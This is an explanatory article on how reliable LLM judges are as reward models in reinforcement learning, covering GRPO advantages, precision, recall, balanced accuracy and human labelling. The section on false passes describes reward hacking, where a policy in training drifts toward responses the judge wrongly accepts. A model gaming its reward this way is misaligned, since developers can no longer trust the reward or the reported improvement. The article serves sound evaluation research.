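# How reliable LLM judges are as reward models: precision and recall against rule checkers and human labels, and the effect of stronger base models

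## What an LLM judge does when it supplies the reward

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads a response and decides whether it is correct or meets a stated requirement. Developers use judges to compare finished models on benchmarks. During training, they also convert a judge's verdict into a numerical reward and use it to update the model that wrote the response.

This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives rewards for them and shifts towards the kinds of answers that earn more. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an answer key or a set of tests. Developers often use an LLM judge for tasks that have neither, such as explaining a diagnosis clearly or replying politely to a complaint.

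### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, describes the training loop. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several responses to a prompt, and a grader scores each one. An update to the policy's weights then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with the next prompt. In the broad sense, a *reward model* is any model whose output serves as the score, so an LLM judge used as the grader is a reward model.

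What counts is how a score compares with its neighbours. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), measures each response against the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, write the comparison as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result $A_i$ is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy writes four responses and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25, so the passing response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about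 −0.6. If all four pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

An LLM judge that supplies the reward has to score many responses during training. For *VERIF*, a method for training models to follow instructions, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 22,000 instructions and sampled 16 responses per prompt, which gives roughly 350,000 responses to score in one full pass through the data.

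A judge's text has to be converted into a numeric reward. NVIDIA's tutorial for its NeMo Gym software shows how, using a task that trains models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. The judge sees the request and the policy's response, writes a short analysis, and ends with one of two fixed labels, for "complied" or "refused". Code then searches the judge's text for the labels and assigns a reward of 1.0 for "complied", 0.0 for "refused", and 0.5 if it finds neither. The code uses the first label it finds, so if the judge writes the wrong label during its analysis, the reward contradicts its conclusion.

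### Code, models and people as sources of a verdict

The verdict can come from a *rule checker* (a program), an LLM judge or a human expert. Training runs mix the first two. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of about 105,000 prompts with a different check for each domain. For mathematics, a program tidies up the final answer and compares it with the reference using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. For code, a program runs test cases, and for instructions with precise constraints, it calls a function for each constraint. An LLM judge, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode switched off, graded only general chat, which made up about a fifth of the prompts.

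Grading with code is fast, costs almost nothing per verdict and gives the same answer every time. But it checks only what someone wrote down in advance, and it can be too rigid. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a benchmark whose grader marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The guide recommends using code wherever possible, a model where code isn't enough, and people to validate the rest.

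The cost of using an LLM judge depends heavily on the model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of grading answers to HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, checking one criterion per call, cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks. GPT-oss 20B, checking up to three per call with less reasoning, cost $0.08. Developers can also run a judge on their own hardware. Gemma 4 26B would grade 96,000 responses in about 14 hours on a single H100 data-centre chip.

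Human experts can't practically grade that many responses. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading a response), at 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 each. Grading a response against a finished rubric should be faster than writing one, but even at a minute each, 96,000 responses would take 1,600 hours, and the training loop would have to wait for the grades. So people mostly work outside the loop, writing criteria and labelling samples that test the judge. Their labels are also imperfect. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, two experts grading the same responses agreed with each other about as well as the better LLM judges agreed with them.

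A reward can combine scores from several graders. In an example from OpenAI, the model being trained answers questions about a fictional company's security. A string check tests whether its answer of "yes", "no" or "needs review" is correct, GPT-4o scores its explanation between 0 and 1, and the two scores count equally.

### Hard and soft constraints

A single instruction can also need both a rule checker and an LLM judge. Peng and colleagues call a requirement a *hard constraint* if simple rules can verify it, as with length, format or a required keyword. Checking a *soft constraint*, such as one on style, requires understanding what the text means.

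*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests judges one constraint at a time, gives a small example that contains both. The instruction asks for two sentences that avoid the letter "e", with correct grammar and real words. The response is: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two sentences, correct grammar and real words, so it passes the first and third constraints. But the letter appears once in "near", once in "lone" and twice in "tree", so the human label for the second constraint is "no". The error is easy to miss because the response reads smoothly and its first sentence obeys the rule.

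A single line of code can check the constraint on the letter. Counting sentences is slightly harder, since a program that counts full stops would miscount "Dr. Smith". Grammar and word use need a reader. The boundary between hard and soft constraints therefore depends partly on how much work someone puts into the checker. Peng and colleagues use code only for length, format and keywords, and leave everything else to the judge. Benchmarks that rely on code alone can test only hard constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes one such benchmark, IFEval, which covers response length, keyword inclusion and output format.

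The reward also depends on how the verdicts are combined. Peng and colleagues score the hard constraints as a set and the soft constraints as a set, each 0 or 1, and average the two scores, so the fox response would get 0.5. The instruction-following check in *Olmo 3* gives 1 only if every constraint is met, so the same response would get 0. With equal credit for each constraint, it would get two thirds. If a judge checked the letter rule and missed the four e's, the reward would be 1 under any of these schemes.

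### Forms of judging

Marking each constraint separately, as in the fox example, is one way to set a judge's task. With a rubric, the verdicts usually carry weights. Plesner and colleagues follow HealthBench's scoring:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Each verdict $v_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight $w_j$ is negative for behaviour that the rubric penalises. An invented rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus 4 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A response that advises the call but also recommends the drug earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the drug recommendation, the reward is 0.625, five times as high.

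A judge can give several verdicts in one call. Plesner and colleagues let their cheaper judges mark up to three criteria at a time. To save computation, Peng and colleagues asked for a single yes or no on all the soft constraints together. Anthropic instead suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of quality.

A judge can also give one score to the whole response. The Olmo 3 developers did this for open-ended chat, asking for a number between 0 and 1. This is convenient because it needs no rubric, but a developer can't tell from a score of 0.7 which requirements the judge checked or which ones it thought the response failed.

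When a trusted answer exists, the judge can compare the response with it. This is easier in principle, because the judge only has to check whether the two answers are equivalent rather than solve the problem. NVIDIA warns that a judge may still favour the text in a particular position, and one of its graders can run a second pass with the two answers swapped.

A fourth form is the choice between two responses. Peng and colleagues used it to test possible graders before training, giving each an instruction and two responses and asking which followed the instruction better. It's awkward as a reward because sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the winner of a pair may still violate the instruction. A judge that picks winners well may therefore be poor at deciding whether a single response should pass.

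The judge may be a general model working from a prompt or a model trained for grading. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "reward model" in a narrower sense than the one above, for a model trained to output a single number reflecting human preferences. It contrasts these with LLM judges, which typically reason in text before answering yes or no. A developer can give a prompted judge a new criterion by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model in this narrower sense has its standard stored in its weights. The developer also has to choose a cut-off for the reward model's scores before counting its mistakes as wrong passes or wrong failures.

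Many graders fall between a general LLM judge and a rule checker. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares general models with models fine-tuned only to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on verdicts from QwQ-32B, and policies trained against it did about as well as those trained against the larger model. The 4-billion-parameter grader in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) writes its own criteria from the instruction and can run code before it decides, so it has features of both a judge and a rule checker.

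### False passes, false rejections and the policy's response to them

A judge can err by accepting a bad response (a *false pass*) or rejecting a good one (a *false rejection*). Gupta and Joshi find that programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting good responses, while LLM judges err mostly by accepting bad ones, with exceptions on both sides. Precision and recall are more useful measures than accuracy because accuracy counts both errors together.

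The comparison within a group gives the two errors different effects. Imagine 16 responses that all contain the forbidden letter, and a judge that misses it in just one. By the GRPO formula the lucky response gets an advantage of nearly 3.9, and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. The policy moves firmly towards a response that was no better than the rest, and towards whatever feature of it got past the judge. Now suppose that one of the 16 does obey the rule and the judge rejects it along with the others. All the rewards are zero and no update follows. The policy has missed a lesson without learning a false one. (In a group where other responses pass, a false rejection does more harm, since it pushes the policy away from a good answer.)

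On a leaderboard, the same error in one response out of 16 would probably do little damage. The judge there grades a fixed set of responses, usually from models that never trained against it, and the ranking stays the same if its errors affect all entrants equally. A policy in training keeps producing new responses, and every update makes the ones the judge overrated more common. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, some judges will approve a response that consists only of a colon. That weakness could go unnoticed in a leaderboard judge for years, because hardly any entrant would submit a colon. In training, the reward will reinforce the colon response if the policy happens to produce it often enough.

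Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models recheck the verdicts. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the rubric credit the policy had newly gained. By the end they rejected 65%, even though the training reward had kept rising. Yet *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that research on rubric rewards has usually relied on one judge model and treated the choice as a fixed implementation detail.

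An imperfect judge does not always ruin the policy it trains. Plesner and colleagues found that two inexpensive ways of choosing a judge produced policies that scored, on average, within 1 to 3 points of those trained with the best judge they tried. But training with a weak judge, LFM2 24B, left their smallest policy scoring well below where it had started.

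## Choosing measures that show missed errors

False passes and false rejections harm training in different ways, so a test of a judge should count them separately. The test needs a sample of responses with *reference labels*, which are verdicts from people, code or both that the developer treats as true. A *confusion matrix* counts the four possible outcomes of comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels.

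| | Judge passes it | Judge flags a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Response meets the constraint** | correct pass (TP) | false rejection (FN) |
| **Response violates the constraint** | false pass (FP) | caught violation (TN) |

The letters stand for true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative. They follow from treating "meets the constraint" as the positive class.

### The formulas and a worked example

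Three ratios answer the most useful questions about a judge:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{error-detection recall}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that deserved to pass. Recall is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and error-detection recall is the share of violations that it catches. The precision of the judge's flags, TN/(TN + FN), is the share of flags that are right.

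F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and each class has its own:

$$F1_{\text{pass}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}\qquad F1_{\text{flag}}=\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}$$

*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and error-detection recall, so a judge that passes everything gets 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Suppose responses meet a constraint in 800 of 1,000 checks and violate it in the other 200. A judge passes 95% of the compliant responses and catches half the violations, which gives 760 true positives, 40 false negatives, 100 true negatives and 100 false positives. The policy then improves until its responses meet the constraint in 960 of 1,000 checks and violate it in 40, while the judge's two rates stay the same.

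| Measure | Judge, 800 met | Pass everything, 800 met | Judge, 960 met | Pass everything, 960 met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 80.0% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Precision of a pass | 88.4% | 80.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Precision of a flag | 71.4% | no flags | 29.4% | no flags |
| Recall | 95.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Error-detection recall | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| F1, pass | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.964 | 0.980 |
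| F1, flag | 0.588 | 0 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.752 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.490 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 50.0% | 72.5% | 50.0% |

The judge's accuracy rises by seven points although the judge hasn't changed, and it ends up lower than the accuracy of a judge that passes every response. Its flags become much less reliable. Only 20 of the 68 it now raises are correct, so most of its penalties fall on responses that met the constraint. The two recalls and their average stay the same.

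Holding the judge's rates fixed is a favourable assumption. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that the policy can drift towards errors the judge misses, and if it does, error-detection recall will also fall.

The same distortion appears in real tests. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of about 91%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, and the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. With the same proportion of invalid feedback, its accuracy would be about 82%, nine points lower than that judge's, but its balanced accuracy would be eight points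 higher.

With very rare errors, a near-perfect score can mean nothing at all. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether explanations of computer code were accurate. In one sample its labels matched an author's on 102 of 105 responses. But it had marked every explanation accurate, and so missed all three that weren't. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0. (Three errors are also too few to condemn the judge. One that catches half of all errors would miss three in a row one time in eight.)

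### Balanced accuracy and the strength of the reward

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure for choosing between judges. They start from Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J=\text{recall}+\text{error-detection recall}-1=2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1$$

When the true pass rate changes, the judge's pass rate changes by J times as much. The judge in the example has a J of 0.45. The policy's true pass rate rose from 80% to 96%, a gain of 16 points, but the judge's pass rate rose from 86% to 93.2%, a gain of 7.2 points. A developer watching the reward curve would see less than half of the improvement.

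When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, J is also the difference in average reward between responses that meet the constraint and responses that violate it. Here those averages are 0.95 and 0.50, so J is 0.45. If J is zero, both kinds of response receive the same average reward.

Judge errors can also make a pass rate too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates the policy's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. If both error rates are known, the pass rate can be corrected. In the worked example, which uses different error rates, an observed pass rate of 0.932 gives (0.932 − 0.5)/0.45 = 0.96, the true accuracy. This corrects only the average over many responses, so errors in individual rewards remain.

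One of Collot and colleagues' comparisons shows how much the choice of measure matters. In a set of 1,000 responses with 83 safety violations, Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Accuracy, F1 for violations and macro-F1 all favour B. Balanced accuracy favours A, by 81% to 75%. (Passing everything would beat both on accuracy, at 91.7%.)

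They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Some of the simulated judges were worse than a coin toss, and few developers would consider such judges, so the size of the advantage may differ in real choices.

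A single number is still not quite enough for training. In another comparison, Judge A caught 50 of 200 cases in the rarer class with 20 false alarms, and Judge B caught 40 with none. A's balanced accuracy is about one point higher, but a developer for whom false alarms are a serious problem could sensibly pick B. Collot and colleagues want one number because a pair can leave the ranking unclear. That is a fair point about leaderboards, but someone choosing a reward should look at the recall for both classes.

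### Which class a study calls positive

Papers disagree about the positive class, so the same mistake can have opposite names. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, a false positive is a wrong solution that the judge accepts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, a missed violation is a false negative. *SLMJury* found that false positives made up 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. *UDHRBench* found more false negatives than false positives for Grok, Gemini and Fanar. Those findings sound contradictory, but both describe lenient judges. (ChatGPT leaned the other way in *UDHRBench*.)

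Some studies avoid the problem. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, reports "success recall" and "failure recall" separately, and finds that the first is high and the second low for most judges. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) labels a satisfied criterion 1 but reports only balanced accuracy and macro-F1, which are the same whichever class is treated as positive.

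| Study | Positive class | Where missed violations appear |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | valid feedback | low true negative rate |
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | correct answer | low specificity |
| *SLMJury* | correct solution | false positives |
| Pan and colleagues | satisfied criterion | only within combined scores |
| Collot and colleagues, safety comparison | violation | low recall |
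| *UDHRBench* | violation | false negatives |
| *OSReward* | names both classes | low failure recall |

### Easy and hard violations

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how many violations a test contains, but it does depend on how easy they are to spot. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested four judges on answers from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which had been told to satisfy a constraint in some answers and break it in others. The judges caught 98.1–98.8% of the violations and passed 84.9–91.1% of the good answers, so they were more likely to reject a good answer than to miss a violation. The violations were probably easy to catch because a model told to break a rule breaks it thoroughly, while a model trying to follow one slips on a single word. A policy in training mostly makes the second kind of error.

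Pan and colleagues instead used ordinary model responses and sorted the criteria by how long four judge models kept disagreeing about them. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easier set and 56.0% on the harder one. Selecting criteria for disagreement was bound to produce low scores, so the 56.0% doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do on a typical batch.

### MCJudgeBench: accuracy against macro-F1

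Lee and colleagues built MCJudgeBench from 141 instructions in two existing benchmarks, InFoBench and ComplexBench. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write the responses because stronger models satisfy nearly every constraint and leave few errors for a judge to find. People labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instances and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

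Each judge received the instruction, the response and the full list of constraints, and returned one label per constraint. The last three columns of the table below show the share of labels that changed in the tests described in the next part. The bottom row shows calculated values for a judge that always answers "yes".

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Repeated runs | Altered prompt | Altered response |
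|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 77.5% | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.1% | 0.607 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 85.5% | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
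| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 83.6% | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only three of the eleven set-ups beat the constant "yes" on accuracy, by two to five constraints out of 653. The other eight still found violations, since their macro-F1 scores are all well above 0.306, but they mislabeled enough other constraints to offset the gain in accuracy.

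Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning by 2.7 points on accuracy but trails it by 0.12 on macro-F1. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the judge that was weaker on the rarer labels.

Macro-F1 has its own weakness here, since a third of the score depends on the 33 partial cases. The benchmark's confusion matrices show each judge's recall for each label, which is the share of cases with that true label that the judge got right. Recall was highest for "yes", generally lower for "no" and usually lowest for "partial". Most judges marked partial cases "yes" more often than "partial".

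With a pass/fail reward, a missed error is a false pass. If an instruction requires three sections, the judge could pass a response with only two, giving the policy full credit and no additional reward for writing the third.

### Stability

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the output vary. The share of constraints on which the five labels weren't all the same ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. It was 24.2% for Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three judges that beat "yes" on accuracy.

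Even small disagreement rates add up over a list of constraints. Any two runs of Qwen3.5-4B disagreed on 12.8% of constraints on average. If the disagreements were independent, two gradings of one response against five constraints would disagree on at least one constraint about half the time. For Haiku without reasoning, this would happen less than 8% of the time. Since GRPO compares responses within a group, these differences can push the policy towards one of two equally good answers for no reason.

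The other two tests removed the randomness and altered either the prompt or the response. Lee and colleagues altered prompts by reordering the constraints, reformatting the list or moving the sections around. For responses, they used 201 paraphrases and rearrangements that people had checked to confirm that the correct labels stayed the same. Altering the prompt usually changed more of the judges' labels than altering the response did.

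A stable label can still be wrong, as the bottom row of the table shows. Alterations that affected whether a label was correct made right labels wrong about as often as they made wrong labels right.

Some changes to a prompt push verdicts in one direction, and an inconsistency rate won't show that. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts given to a judge that graded answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, which was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. When the examples leaned equally far towards rejection, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of that consensus. The paper tested only one set of examples that leaned towards acceptance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it is worth comparing pass rates before and after adding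 examples to a judge's prompt.

### Verdicts that never reach the reward

A judge's output may be unreadable or missing, and excluding those cases can make the judge look more reliable than it is. Llama 3.2 3B changed 10.5% of its labels under altered prompts, but 27.6% when Lee and colleagues counted unreadable outputs as changes. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the required format. Missing verdicts aren't always random. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's safety filter blocked it from judging a disproportionate number of the responses that violated human rights, which are the cases needed to measure error detection.

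A judge can also notice an error without lowering the reward. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose LLM judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. The pass/fail gate failed none of them because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A policy trained on that gate would have received full reward every time. A test of the judge therefore has to score the reward that the training code receives.

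### What pairwise accuracy hides

Class balance is not a problem when a judge chooses between two responses, and Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for such tests. But a judge can score well on pairs and still miss many violations.

The judge in the worked example catches half of the violations. Suppose it checks each response separately and prefers the one with more passes, with ties broken by a coin toss. When the two responses differ on a single constraint, it picks the better one 72.5% of the time. When the worse response violates three constraints that the better one meets, and the judge's errors are independent, it picks correctly about 90% of the time, because catching one of the three violations is usually enough to settle the comparison. But it still misses half the violations, so a reward that counts satisfied constraints would credit the worse response with 1.5 of the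 three on average.

A judge can therefore score 90% on pairwise comparisons with an error-detection recall of only 50%. Pan and colleagues raise the related objection that tests of whole responses don't measure whether the judge got each criterion right. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate F1 scores for followed and violated constraints.

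## Labelling by people, and how close judges come to them

Precision, recall and balanced accuracy are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Those labels usually come from people, who also miss violations and disagree about borderline cases. A judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time could be mediocre or as good as a human annotator, depending on how often a second person would agree with those labels.

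### How people make the labels

Wen and colleagues describe the labelling process in detail for IF-RewardBench, which they released in March 2026. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models.

The work starts with splitting each instruction into constraints. A model drafted a checklist for each instruction that lacked one. Annotators then corrected the lists, looking for vague items, missing constraints, invented constraints, wrong paraphrases and constraints that a later message had cancelled. Each item had to contain a single requirement and make sense on its own. The final lists average 5.4 constraints. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because neither people nor judges will check a constraint that is missing from the list.

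Where instructions came with checking scripts from earlier benchmarks, Wen and colleagues used those scripts for the labels. For the rest, they recruited 22 annotators, mostly students and recent graduates, who first had to pass a test. Two annotators independently marked each constraint as followed or not followed and gave a short reason. An inspector then reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases, and settled the final labels through discussion (*adjudication*). An error that both annotators made could be caught only if the inspector's sample included it.

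The annotators also judged which responses were better. One response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. Two people checked each pair, and Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2% that both considered correct and unambiguous. In the finished benchmark, the responses follow 74.6% of the constraints. The dataset cost about $15,000.

### What kappa measures

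Cohen's kappa compares two annotators' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned passes and failures at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the first round of labelling for IF-RewardBench, the two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. Kappa was lower because responses followed most constraints, which makes chance agreement likely. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 76%, which two people would reach if each passed about 86% of constraints at random. The annotators therefore beat chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 24.

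The same figures suggest that the two annotators often disagreed about violations. If both flagged violations equally often, each agreed with only about seven in ten of the other's flags.

When annotators later cross-checked the labels, they agreed with the final verdicts 95% of the time, and kappa rose to 0.87. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign of high quality, but the rise probably overstates the improvement. The cross-checkers could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, which made agreement more likely. The mix of labels had also changed. About a quarter of the constraints in the final set are violations, which lowers chance agreement to about 62%. With that mix, the original 92% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79.

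Human disagreement limits what we can conclude from a judge's score. If two annotators disagree on 8% of pass/fail verdicts, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 4%. A judge that matches the final labels on 96% of verdicts may be as accurate as a person. A judge that matches 98% may be more accurate still, or it may just decide borderline cases the same way as the people who set the final labels.

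### People and the best judge on IF-RewardBench

Wen and colleagues measured human performance by having a separate group of annotators and inspectors label the responses using the same procedure, then scoring the group against the final labels. The human baseline therefore reflects a small team's work, and one person working alone would probably score lower. Of the 22 judge models they tested, Gemini-3-Pro came closest to the human baseline.

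| Measure | People | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1, followed constraints | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| F1, violations | 0.744 | 0.681 |
| Rank correlation | 0.755 | 0.609 |

The scores on followed constraints are close, but a judge that passed everything would get about 0.85 there, so judges have little room to differ. The gap in scores on violations is more informative.

An F1 of about 0.68 on violations is compatible with quite different recalls, such as 60% if the judge is right in 80% of its flags, or 80% if it is right in 60%. Wen and colleagues report only F1, even in their appendices, but recall can be estimated from the two F1 scores and the share of followed constraints, which together determine the confusion matrix. By this estimate, people caught about 68% of the violations in the final labels and Gemini-3-Pro about 60%, while both passed about 95% of the followed constraints. The estimate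 is rough because the F1 scores are averages over separate examples.

The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is roughly the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Ignoring ties, people ordered about 88% of pairs correctly and Gemini-3-Pro about 80%. Of the three measures, this one is closest to GRPO training, which also compares responses to the same prompt. In IF-RewardBench, as in training, all the responses to an instruction come from one model. But the annotators had removed the doubtful pairs, so a judge would probably make more mistakes on a typical training group.

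Dedicated reward models, which developers train to score or compare responses, did much worse. They had to assess whole responses without a checklist, and the best reached a rank correlation of 0.133, compared with 0.513 for Gemini-3-Flash on the same task. In some of the test instructions, the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, conflicts with the user's latest message. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges preferred responses that obeyed the user, and did worse than random guessing on these cases.

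In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an older judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two experts on 250 responses. The constraints required judging meaning, such as whether a response kept a consistent tone or supported every claim. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.94, while the judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83. The paper describes the judge as highly reliable, but if these figures are the fraction of verdicts that matched, the judge disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other.

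### Labels written with the help of models

Human labelling is slow, so Pan and colleagues had models write the labels for RUBRICEVAL, also released in March 2026. They started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked. Four models from different developers served as *base judges*: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labelling had three stages:

1. Each base judge marked a response against its whole list of criteria in one pass. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
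2. The base judges marked the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. Where all four now agreed, their verdict became the label. This produced the easy set, with 2,034 items.
3. Two *meta-judges*, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the base judges' reasons on the criteria still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. Where the two agreed, their verdict became the label. This produced the hard set, with 1,452 items. Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

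They first tried this method on 506 items with human labels. When the four base judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed items, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, o3 alone 79.9%, and the two meta-judges 85.4% when they agreed. For the finished benchmark, two people labelled a random sample of 160 items. Their labels matched the models' on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.70. Based on the trial, the expected match was about 92% for a sample with the benchmark's mix of easy and hard items, so the final labels may be less accurate than the trial suggested.

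If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 85%. The best judge on the hard set, o3, has a balanced accuracy of 84.8%, so the benchmark may be of little further use for ranking the top judges.

o3 also helped write those labels. An item entered the hard set only if o3's verdict, given after reading the other judges' reasons, matched the label. When o3 judged the same items without those reasons, it contradicted its own earlier verdict on roughly 15% of them. Its lead over Gemini-3-Pro is less than two points, and its part in the labelling could explain all of that. The advantage isn't automatic, since a version of DeepSeek-R1, the other meta-judge, scored only 73.6%.

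Pan and colleagues selected the hard set in a way that puts the four base judges at a disadvantage. The four were never unanimous on an item in it, so at least one was wrong every time, and their average accuracy on those verdicts couldn't exceed 75%. This limit doesn't apply to judges outside the group. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55.7% is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with Gemini-3-Pro, which wasn't used in the selection.

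This method also can't measure errors where all four base judges overlook a violation in the first stage, because the criterion then disappears from the benchmark. In training, such shared errors would be particularly harmful, because a developer who double-checked the reward with another of these judges would see no problem. Finding them requires labels from people or code.

### Ratings on which people disagree

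People who adjudicate a disputed case assume that it has a right answer. But qualities such as readability may have several reasonable ratings, so researchers often combine the ratings into a *pooled label*, such as the median, and score the judge against that.

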